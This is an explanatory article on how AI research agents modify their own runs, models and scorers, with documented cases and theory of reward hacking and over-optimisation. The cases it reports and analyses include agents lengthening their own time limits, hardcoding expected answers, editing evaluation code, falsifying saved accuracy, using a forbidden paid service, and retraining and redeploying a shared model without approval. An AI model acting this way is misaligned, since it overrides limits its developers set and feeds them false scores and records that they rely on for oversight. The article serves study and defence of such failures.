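# Unintended self-modification by AI research agents: how it arises, why developers did not foresee it, and how to catch it earlier

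## What a research agent is and which parts of itself it can change

An AI research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments or code over many steps with little human input. Developers use such agents to train other models, improve software and try out ideas overnight. They usually give the agent a score for how well it is doing, and some agents have raised that score by changing things their developers meant to leave fixed, such as a time limit, a log or the code that computes the score. People then say the agent modified "itself", but that word can refer to several different things, so it helps to distinguish the agent's parts before asking which of them changed.

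### Model, harness and loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness (which some researchers call a scaffold), the code that gives the model tools, memory, limits and a procedure to follow. The tools let the model read and write files, run commands and search the web. The harness gives the model the state of the work, the model outputs a request to use a tool, and the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input.

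Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, uses "an agent" to mean the harness and the model working together. Counting both makes sense because the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents train small language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own harness and 7.7% in an open-source one.

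The agent also needs a task and a scorer, which is a program, another model or a person that scores the agent's output. A run is one complete attempt at the task.

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public code repository, reduces this setup to three files. The first is the training program for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it. The second contains the data preparation and scoring code, which the agent must not change. The third contains plain-language instructions written by a human. The agent edits the training program, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts held-out validation text. It keeps the edit if the score improved and discards it otherwise. The agent runs about twelve experiments an hour, or roughly a hundred overnight.

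Longer runs involve more judgement. In one that Rank and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours on a single graphics processor to teach a small model to write Python functions. It began training on about 203,000 examples, but the command timed out at 38%. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and training finished. It then traced a crash to a missing configuration file, measured a score of 28.7%, trained again on 30,000 examples and ended at 37.3%, up from zero. When The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system, ran into a time limit, it lengthened the limit instead of shrinking the experiment.

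### The goal and the score

The intended goal is what the developers want the agent to achieve. The measured target is the score or reward they use to train, select or judge it. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair an online shop that charges the wrong tax, and tells it to stop once every test passes. The intended goal is correct tax, and the measured target is the number of failing tests. If one test fails, the agent can satisfy both by fixing the calculation, but it can also reach the target by deleting the test, and the shop will still charge the wrong tax.

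Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving the intended goal. Tampering is reward hacking by changing the scorer, the records or the conditions of the run, so deleting the test is tampering. The agent could have hacked the reward without tampering by leaving the test in place and writing a program that returns the one figure the test expects, whatever the customer bought.

Researchers draw the boundary in different places. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent hardcodes an answer or edits the test files, even when the submitted solution is correct. This rule is easy to check, but it also flags an agent that repaired a broken test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates changes to the tests and their expected outputs from changes to the surrounding evaluation code. Wahi (2026),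 in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, looks at outcomes instead of actions. The warning sign is a score that rises while independently assessed quality falls, though Wahi grants that this misses an exploit that raises the score without changing quality.

Locking the scorer stops tampering but not reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on data-modelling tasks with a read-only scorer and a shortcut planted in the data. Agents that took the shortcut scored well on the public test and badly on a hidden one. Two model judges classed an average of 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking.

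*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behaviour without anything having been planted. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code, wrote programs to identify Quranic verses in speech-recognition transcripts, again with a scorer they could not edit. In all three of its runs, Codex wrote memorised answers into the program, between 19 and 41 verse numbers each time, and its error score was about ten times lower than that of Claude Code, which memorised none. Three runs per agent are too few to establish a trait of either product, but they show that an agent can produce a misleading score without changing the scorer.

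### What an agent can change

The table sets out the layers that may lie within an agent's reach. Few agents can change all six.

| Layer | A legitimate change | An unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment code: the program that the task asks the agent to improve | Trying a new design, setting or algorithm | Writing the scorer's expected answers into the program |
| Time and resource limits | Shrinking an experiment to fit, or asking a person for more time | Lengthening its own time limit, or using a paid service that the rules forbid |
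| Harness: instructions, tools, memory, permissions | Proposing a better tool or instruction for a person to approve | Widening its own permissions, or leaving unrequested notes for later runs |
| Records: logs, saved results, version history | Logging every experiment, failures included | Replacing a measured result with a better one |
| Scorer | Reporting a suspected error for a person to correct | Deleting a failing test, or editing the code that computes the score |
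| Underlying model: the model that drives the agent | Training on new data under a procedure that developers set up | Switching to another model, or retraining itself, without permission |

The studies above contain real examples of several of these entries. Both agents in the Quran study flagged a label in the scoring data as probably wrong, and the researchers corrected it after the experiments. Agents in the same study also wrote notes addressed to "future runs" into persistent memory, which nobody had requested. In *PostTrainBench*, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged a ban on using a paid service to generate training data, spent hours on failed attempts and then used the service anyway. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule had dropped out of the text the model could still see, so this unwanted change may have begun when the agent lost access to the rule. In early versions of the benchmark,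 an agent edited the scoring framework to inflate its results. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted a ready-made model in place of the one it had failed to train. This substitution changed the experiment's output but not the model driving the agent.

Edits are classified mostly by whether they were permitted. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, make this precise by asking whether an edit breaks an obligation, regardless of what the model intended. For instance, a record must match the event it describes, and an action must stay within its permitted boundary. They also sort edits by whether the affected code runs a variant of the agent, evaluates it, selects it, records the result or passes material on to later rounds. In their opening illustration, two lines inside an otherwise harmless change replace the accuracy with a perfect value just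 before the system saves it. The evaluation itself is sound, so an inspector who checks only the scoring code would miss the false record.

An agent can sometimes edit its own scorer, though many people assume it can't. In machine-learning work, as *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) points out, the scorer is often just another script in the folder where the agent works. The paper tested agents built on two small open models and did not tell them to cheat. In about half of the episodes, the agent proposed or made an edit to the evaluation code. When the score was computed from a clean copy stored elsewhere, none of those edits affected it. The count includes any change to the evaluation file, even clumsy ones, so it is better evidence of how exposed the scorer was than of how often the models set out to cheat.

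Layers also differ in how easily a person can see a change and undo it. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, ranks an agent's written self-description as easy to inspect and reverse, its memory as harder and its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets) as hardest. A small experiment supports part of the ranking. Tallam rewrote an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under that description and then restored the original text. The unaltered agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness and the altered one 7.0. After the restoration the agent still scored 5.4, so about two-thirds of the shift survived in memory. The test used only five tasks and a model as judge, but it is plausible that undoing the visible edit leaves behind whatever the agent stored while the edit was in force.

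### Built to rewrite itself, or doing so unasked

Some systems modify themselves by design. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps a pool of the resulting versions. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) describes a more contained procedure. Short diagnostic runs show where the research process fails, and the system proposes edits to its harness. The edited versions and the existing one are then compared under equal resource limits to decide which to use. In *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), an agent that develops recommendation models can propose and validate changes to its own tools or instructions, but a human must approve them before deployment.

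Such changes can be useful and ordinary. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives the example of an automatically improved harness with instructions for the agent to save each verified gain and restore its best version before it finishes.

Some agents alter their own runs without being asked. Their developers gave them a task and the ability to edit files, and they used that ability to change the conditions of the task. Wang and colleagues studied one such system, ScientistOne, an automated research agent with no built-in mechanism for evolving its harness. Their model auditor flagged tampering in 29.6% of ScientistOne's iterations. This figure is an estimate, because on test edits with known answers the auditor caught about three-quarters of the tampering and wrongly flagged about 6% of the harmless edits.

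The two situations overlap. A system can have permission to rewrite its harness but not to falsify its results, and it can do both in a single edit. "Unintended self-modification" therefore includes some changes made by agents that developers built to modify themselves.

News reports that call an agent "self-modifying" usually mean that it edited files, and seldom that it retrained its own weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two by describing an agent as a pair, the model's weights and the scaffold around them. Changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse, while changes to the weights take much more computation and affect the model's behaviour in general. The survey excludes the temporary state of a run, such as the current plan, which normally disappears when the task ends. In Karpathy's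 repository, an agent works overnight on one Python file that trains a separate, small model, and the agent's own weights do not change, although the repository opens with a joke set in a future where the research code has become "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension".

### Three places where optimisation happens

A score can push an agent towards cheating even if the agent's weights stay fixed during a run, because scores can shape behaviour in three places and only one of them involves training.

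Within a run, the agent reads its latest score and revises its work. The model itself does not change, but a loop that keeps every edit that raises the score will also keep any shortcut the agent finds. The effect is normally limited to that run's output, unless someone stores the result in a prompt or memory that later runs reuse. Wahi reports a production case in which a model judge accepted 23.1% of a system's explanations before a prompt revision and 80.0% after it. The revised prompt achieved this by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

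Selection among candidates happens outside the agent. A developer or a program generates several outputs, or several versions of an agent, and keeps the one with the highest score. The simplest form is best-of-n, which draws n answers from a model and returns the one that scores highest. Selection adds no behaviour that the model could not already produce, but it makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. If a model cheats in one attempt out of a hundred, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of containing at least one cheat, and if cheating earns the highest score, best-of-n returns that attempt. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the danger as a threshold beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the score but lowers true quality.

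Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A shortcut that was once very improbable can become one the model takes readily, even on tasks it has never seen, with no record in any file a reviewer could read. Wahi argues against any fixed ranking of the three by danger, because a small change can be enough if the exploit is already close to the model's normal behaviour, while a large change may lead to behaviour that the scorer measures accurately. One can also lead to another. An agent may find a shortcut during a run, a selection step may prefer that run, and a developer may then train the next model on it.

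Most documented cases of unintended self-modification come from research and companies' internal testing, and few come from consumer products. Researchers give agents broad permissions and a single number to improve, and they keep logs that let them see afterwards what happened. The Quran study is a partial exception because it used commercial agents on a real product's code and the loophole was accidental, but the researchers still found it in a controlled comparison of the agents' behaviour. Benchmarks such as *BAITBENCH* plant the temptation deliberately. The 57.1% that Prasad and colleagues measured is the rate among agents presented with a shortcut, not the rate at which ordinary coding sessions go wrong.

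## Documented cases: an agent that extended its time limit and one that changed its model

The AI Scientist is an automated research system built by the Japanese company Sakana AI with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) present it as the first system to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper without human help, for less than $15 a paper. A paragraph near the end describes the agent's unexpected actions, including its attempts to extend its time limit. Much of the later argument is about how to describe those actions.

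### How the system ran an experiment

The agent always started from a template, a small working program that a person had supplied. One template trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The agent came up with an idea, planned a list of experiments and edited the template's experiment file to run the first one. It made these edits through Aider, a coding assistant that turns a model's output into changes to files.

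The harness then ran the file. If the file crashed or took too long, the harness returned the error to Aider, which could change the code and try again, up to four times. If the file finished, the agent received the results, wrote notes on them and planned the next experiment, for up to five rounds.

Failures were common. In Lu and colleagues' language-modelling tests, four models generated 172 ideas that the system judged novel, but only 94 got through the experiment stage. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), a separate assessment, found that five of twelve ideas failed because of coding errors, and that the system often cycled through flawed versions of the same code. So the agent was often trying to get rid of an error message by editing code.

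### The three edits

In one run, the agent added code that made the experiment file launch itself again, and the number of running processes grew out of control until a person intervened. In another run, it saved a checkpoint (a stored copy of the model in training) after every update, and the checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

In more than one run, when an experiment ran over its time limit, the agent sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of shortening the experiment. In the published example, it raised the limit from two hours to four, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). That collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour shares two authors with the original paper.

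It's hard to say how often any of this happened. The system could write hundreds of papers in a week, and its developers say only that it tried to extend the limit "in some cases".

### What the agent had to go on

Before the time-out, the agent had an idea to test, a file it could edit freely and an instruction about the command that would run the file. Then it got a message that the run had taken too long.

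The agent could have cleared that error by training for fewer steps, using less data, shrinking the model, making the code faster or raising the time limit from two hours to four. Most of these options make the experiment smaller, and a smaller experiment may no longer test the idea properly. Raising the limit changes one number and keeps the experiment as planned.

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* found that the agent also tended to change very little code from one round to the next. For one idea, the first round added 392 characters to a program of 6,260, the second added four, and the remaining three added none. An agent that makes such small edits is more likely to change a number than to redesign a training run.

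A human research assistant would probably have guessed that the limit wasn't theirs to change, since somebody might be paying for the machine or other experiments might be waiting for it. But as far as anyone can tell from the published code, the agent wasn't told what the limit was for, or that it differed from the hundreds of other things in the file it was free to change.

The agent's same tendency to fix whatever blocked it also helped the developers. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create an output folder in one of their templates, and the agent fixed the resulting error in every run that produced a paper from that template. Nobody had given it permission to do that either. A missing folder and an expired time limit both appear to the agent as errors that it can clear with an edit. The developers hadn't told it that they wanted the folder problem fixed but the time limit left alone.

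Lu and colleagues did write a rule for a different problem. In an early prompt, they told the agent always to include confidence intervals and ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The agent didn't always have the computing budget to run them, and it sometimes invented an entire table of ablation results. They say they resolved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed. They could write that rule only because they had already seen the invented tables.

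More recent prompts are more explicit about what is off limits. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) prints the prompt for an agent that rewrites its own code. The prompt forbids changes to the tests, the evaluation infrastructure and the files that runs produce, which would prevent a good deal of tampering if the agent obeys. But it doesn't mention time limits, so an agent in The AI Scientist's position would still have to infer that it shouldn't change them.

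### Did the agent modify its own code?

Sakana's developers described the agent as "modifying and launching its own execution script". *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the three edits as a single pattern in which the agent gave itself more computing time, more storage and more copies of itself. The post connected this to instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources, though it described this case as a harmless toy example.

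A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, went through the released code and disagreed, arguing that the agent had probably changed the experiment file, which it had instructions to edit. In the released version, the time limit is in the harness, which the agent can't edit. But the screenshot that Sakana published shows a change to timing code that looks like the timing code in the experiment templates, so the limit was probably in the experiment file at the time. Nostalgebraist also found no instruction in the prompts or code comments to leave the limit alone.

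The other two edits look even less alarming on this reading. According to the prompt, "we will run the command" after each change, and the proposed change had to use the same command format. An agent could easily misread this to mean that its change should run the command, and an edit based on that misreading would make the file launch itself. Nostalgebraist regards the checkpoints as a plain mistake that wasted time and storage and gained the agent nothing.

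This reconstruction is partly guesswork. The screenshots didn't match anything in the released logs, and none of the released templates contains a time limit of this kind, so nostalgebraist had to assume that an earlier version did. That version might even have included a note about the limit. Still, the reconstruction fits the 2024 paper's statement that the relaunching code was in "the experiment file".

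The developers' descriptions of the agent's environment don't quite agree. Dharna and colleagues repeat the phrase about the "execution script" and write that the agent worked in a "controlled sandbox", an isolated environment that restricts what code can reach. The 2024 paper says the system had "minimal direct sandboxing". The 2024 wording deserves more trust because it is closer to the events and comes from a passage warning other people about running the code. If it is right, the agent didn't escape containment, because very little was in place.

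"Modified its own code" therefore overstates the case. The agent changed an experiment, but not its harness or underlying model. Dharna and colleagues include a case that fits the stronger language better. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, found a way to alter the stored answer it was supposed to match. This is tampering with the scorer, which nobody has reported The AI Scientist doing.

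The problem remains despite this objection. The developers meant their limit to hold, and the agent tried to remove it because it was in the way. Another commenter on *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger* compares the agent to a junior engineer who gets a failing test to pass by increasing a timeout. The engineer isn't trying to deceive anyone but has misunderstood what the test was for. The commenter points out that the barrier is removed whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

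A longer time limit can also make experimental results misleading. Lu and colleagues warn that their system has trouble running fair comparisons that control for running time. If a new method trains for four hours and the baseline for two, the new method may do better because of the extra time. Unless someone notices the changed limit, the paper will attribute the improvement to the method. This would be reward hacking, although the developers don't report that it happened.

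The paper does describe misleading results with a different cause. In the language-modelling template, a few of the agent's ideas gave the model information about the text it was supposed to predict, which improved its score without making it better at predicting. These ideas stayed within the time limit and used no extra resources, so nobody would have caught them by watching for an agent that seeks more computing power.

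### What the developers recommended

Lu and colleagues recommended strict sandboxing, with the agent's code run in a container (an isolated environment on the machine), no internet access except to a database of scientific papers, and a limit on storage. The storage limit would have dealt with the checkpoints, and a cap on the number of processes in the container would have dealt with the relaunching. The clock for the time limit should run somewhere the agent can't edit. The released code does this by putting the limit in the harness, which works equally well whether the agent is confused or deliberately trying to get around the limit.

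The developers also told users to check the agent's code by hand before trusting its results, and the system keeps copies of the files it runs so that people can do this. They told Dharna and colleagues that attempts like these are "easy to spot and patch" at current capabilities, and asked how oversight could keep up with a more devious agent.

That is probably right about a doubled number in a file of a couple hundred lines, if somebody opens the file. It is less reassuring for a system that can produce hundreds of papers in a week. Peer review isn't a reliable check either. A paper from a later version of the system has passed review at a workshop, but reviewers usually judge the manuscript and don't go through every edit behind it.

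In another anecdote from the same collection, researchers trained a controller to hold plasma steady inside a fusion reactor. It succeeded partly by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Any engineer would have known to avoid this, but nobody had thought to build that constraint into the training. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it, and it still controlled the plasma.

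### An agent that retrained the model it ran on

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, describes an agent that changed its underlying model. That summer, Martin (2026) had reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real computer systems during the firm's tests.

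The September experiment used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and retrain. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that the agent had to maintain. Both copies loaded their weights from the same saved file. Companies that host their own models may well do the same, since it is convenient to use one capable model for several jobs.

The application translated plain-English requests into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular had invented for the experiment. At the start, it scored 0% on held-out queries. The company told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly, without mentioning training. The agent could access the application's code, the evaluation tools, the model's weights, the training tools and the system for deploying a new model.

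The agent concluded that the shared model was causing the problem, so it fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new examples) and put the new version into service. From then on, the new version powered the application and every future instance of the coding agent. The agent could instead have tried to fix the software around the model, for instance by adding the rules of kelp to the application's instructions.

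Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, so counting the agents that suggest retraining will overestimate how many would actually replace a model.

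In Irregular's experiments, a retrained model also absorbed sensitive information and could reproduce it later without access to the original source. Retraining removed a refusal that the model had previously learned. Both changes reached every service and coding agent that used the model, so a repair to a query translator could change how an unrelated application handles a dangerous request.

The agent retrained the model it already had, although the news headline in Collins (2026), *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, suggests that it swapped one model for another. The update affected future instances of the agent more than the one that made it.

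One can raise nostalgebraist's objection here too. Irregular defines agentic self-modification as changing the deployed model without explicit instructions to train, update or deploy one. This definition is broad, because an agent can meet it without violating any instruction. The company asked for a working system and left the training tools accessible to the agent, and fine-tuning is a normal way to improve a model. If the new model translated kelp better, then the agent pursued the intended goal, and this wasn't reward hacking.

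Irregular largely accepts this. It writes in its report that training and deployment may each be legitimate, and that the trouble comes from combining them into a lasting change that nobody separately approved. This seems right, because a company that asks an agent to repair one application hasn't agreed to a new model in all its others.

### How the two cases compare

In both cases, people gave an agent a goal, and the agent removed an obstacle to it using a tool it already had access to. Neither agent needed to want power or survival to do this. The reports don't describe either agent hiding what it had done. Each agent made a decision that its developers would have wanted to make themselves.

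The AI Scientist's edits turned up during ordinary research, so a test didn't provoke them, but its developers published only a few examples and didn't report how many edits there were. Irregular designed its situation, so it could vary the conditions and see which ones mattered. But it gave the agent access to everything it needed, so its results don't show how often agents retrain models in real companies, where fewer agents may have access to the weights and the means to deploy new models.

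The agents also differed greatly in ability. The AI Scientist in 2024 made tiny edits and often couldn't get its own code to run. The agent in the 2026 experiment traced a fault to a model, trained a new version and deployed it. An agent this capable has many more ways to satisfy a loosely worded request, so its developers are less likely to have foreseen them all.

Comparing the old and new experiment files is enough to see that the time limit changed from two hours to four. Retraining is harder to check because it changes the model's weights, the layer that Tallam ranked hardest to inspect and reverse. Since the full effects of retraining are difficult to determine, Irregular wants separate controls on whether the agent may change the model at all and on how people will evaluate and approve the new version.

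## How the measured target comes apart from the intended goal

When The AI Scientist raised its time limit from two hours to four, it resolved the immediate error, but its developers had wanted an experiment that finished within two hours. To distinguish the intended goal from the measured target, let x be anything an agent might produce, such as a program or a set of results. U(x) is how well x achieves the intended goal, and R(x) is the measured target, the score that x receives. Developers care about U but can usually compute only R, so they have the agent search for an x with a high R and hope that U is high too.

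A program that passes more tests usually works better. But a search compares many candidates and returns the one with the highest score R. If R(x) = U(x) + E(x), where U is real quality and E is the error in the score, a candidate can have the highest score because it is good or because it has a large error in its favour. The more candidates the search compares, the more likely it is to find one with a very large error.

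### Where the error comes from

Sometimes the developers never wrote down a constraint, as seems to have happened with The AI Scientist's time limit. Adding a rule is easy once somebody has thought of it, but *The Verification Horizon*, by the team that develops the Qwen models, points out that people often can't state everything they expect until a counterexample shows them what they left out.

In other cases the developers know what they want, but the score only approximates it. Tests cover only some inputs. A reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, learns from a limited number of comparisons and has to extrapolate to the rest.

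The agent may also be able to alter the score. If it edits the scoring file during a run, R can stop measuring U, even if it measured U well at the start.

These problems need different repairs: writing the missing rule, measuring better, or moving the scorer out of reach.

### A rare exploit in a large search

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an exploit that beats every honest score. The chance of at least one exploit in n attempts is 1 − 0.999^n, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts and 99.3% for 5,000. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will return an exploit whenever it has found one. A developer who reads 20 attempts at random has only a 2% chance of seeing an exploit.

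To see how this affects U, suppose also that the quality of honest attempts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scorer measures that quality exactly, and an exploit is worth 0.

| Attempts | Chance that the search returns an exploit | Average true quality of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.01 |

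Searching improves true quality a lot at first, but quality peaks at about 31 attempts, and beyond about 700 the developer would do better to take the first attempt. The average measured score rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to tell when to stop.

A larger search can cancel the benefit of a check for exploits. If the check catches nine exploits in ten, about one attempt in 10,000 still produces an exploit that it misses, so a search of 10,000 attempts again has a 63% chance of including at least one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses this effect for safety filters. Bad candidates that a filter wrongly accepts stay in the pool, and choosing the highest scorer can then favour them.

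The example depends on the exploit scoring higher than every honest attempt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that drawing more candidates can keep helping if correct answers dominate among the very highest scores. Real attempts also aren't independent. An agent that builds on its best version so far needs to find an exploit only once, and later versions may inherit it.

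### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A developer might hope for a score R that is simpler than U but never rises when U falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a score exists. They compare policies, which are rules for how an agent acts in each situation. R and U are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, and raising R never lowers U.

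Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom may lead the robot to neglect the kitchen, but it is unhackable because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A score can also be hackable if it ignores differences in value. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a score of one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same score ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

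So far, we have assumed that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random whether to clean on a given day. Under the intended goal, cleaning the attic on half of all days is worth 0.5, and cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 1. The score that counts only the attic and the bedroom gives 0.5 to the first policy and 0 to the second. It ranks the worse policy higher, so it is now hackable.

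Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If the agent can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, as it can when all random policies are allowed, an unhackable R must either rank all policies exactly as U does or give every policy the same value. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two such sums increase in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that already score close to the maximum are considered.

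For a finite list of policies, however, some useful unhackable score always exists, except in a degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found missing from the original theorem. The developer still has to find that score, and checking it requires knowing how U ranks the policies.

Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A harmful change of policy may exist without any search ever finding it. People sometimes overstate the theorem, as *The Verification Horizon* does when it cites Skalse and calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective". Skalse and colleagues' definition also covers harmless cases where a low score goes with a very good result, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change.

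*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what developers fear. It starts with a score that tracks U on ordinary behaviour, and it counts optimising that score as reward hacking only if the agent ends up doing worse on U than ordinary behaviour does. By this definition, the search in the table above becomes reward hacking at about 700 attempts.

### When the agent can reach the scorer

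The cleaning robot can't change its own reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that can. It uses causal influence diagrams, which have a square for each of the agent's decisions, a circle for each relevant fact about the world, a diamond for each reward, and arrows showing what can affect what. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Even then, the diagram alone can't show whether tampering with it would increase the agent's reward.

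Developers want a research agent to raise its score by writing experiment code that produces better results. If the scoring file is in the same folder as that code, the agent can also raise its score by editing the file, and an agent that simply maximises the score has no reason to avoid doing so.

"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" uses the running example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks by mistake. The agent can correct the reward function by visiting the user. It can also step on two squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between plus one and minus one. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to plus one and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

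One remedy is to have the agent evaluate its future plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. However, preventing an agent from rewriting its goal is not enough to make it accept a correction. Suppose the agent's reward function values rocks, but the user wants it to gather diamonds. If the agent foresees being corrected, it will avoid the user, because after the correction it would stop gathering rocks. If it plans as if its current reward function will last, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds as intended.

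An agent can also feed the reward function false information without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent in effect tapes pictures of diamonds to its own camera. The falsified accuracy in Wang and colleagues' illustration similarly misleads whatever reads the record next. Making the scoring file read-only wouldn't prevent either kind of falsification.

Everitt and colleagues describe designs that remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering, under assumptions that may fail in practice. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The designs are also meant for agents that explicitly plan to maximise a reward, and it is unclear how well that describes a language model in a harness. Isolating the scorer is more practical today, and it worked in Atinafu and Cohen's tests, but Everitt and colleagues don't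 expect it to work indefinitely as agents become more capable. Their designs also don't provide a score that measures the intended goal well, which an agent needs even if it has no reason to tamper.

### Measuring over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly U falls as one searches harder for a high R, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as U. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and used their scores as R. Then they drew n answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest R and checked its U.

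U rose and then fell. In the notation used here, their formula for best-of-n is

U = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α sets how fast U rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. U peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the selected answers are no better than an ordinary one. In best-of-n selection, d grows slowly with n, from about 2.4 at 1,000 answers to only 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

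Larger reward models and more preference data reduced over-optimisation. When a larger language model produced the answers, the search improved them less, but the amount of over-optimisation was about the same. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, which followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d).

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in U mostly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better in its training data, for instance, the model may keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the score doesn't explain the fall, because if R were U plus well-behaved independent noise, selecting for R would still raise U, only more slowly than R.

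"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" expressly leaves out models that actively manipulate the score, because the models it studied weren't capable of it, and warns that its formula might break down for models that are. A research agent that edits its scorer is such a model. The paper's smooth curve is therefore useful as history, but it would be unwise to use it to predict when an agent will tamper with its scorer.

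Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and added conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in training methods without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proved that, for best-of-n, true reward either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. *Whether or Where?* (2026) briefly surveys other work and reports that researchers have analysed catastrophic failures that occur when very large scoring errors are fairly common, and that combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation in some settings.

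*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much preference data a developer needs. It repeats the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of KL or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Searching harder than the data supports gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. More data helps, but slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the square root of log M by only 22%.

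### What hidden tests reveal about coding agents

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that write whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The researchers withhold a second set that combines the features, as real users would. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The gap between the two pass rates estimates how far R exceeds U.

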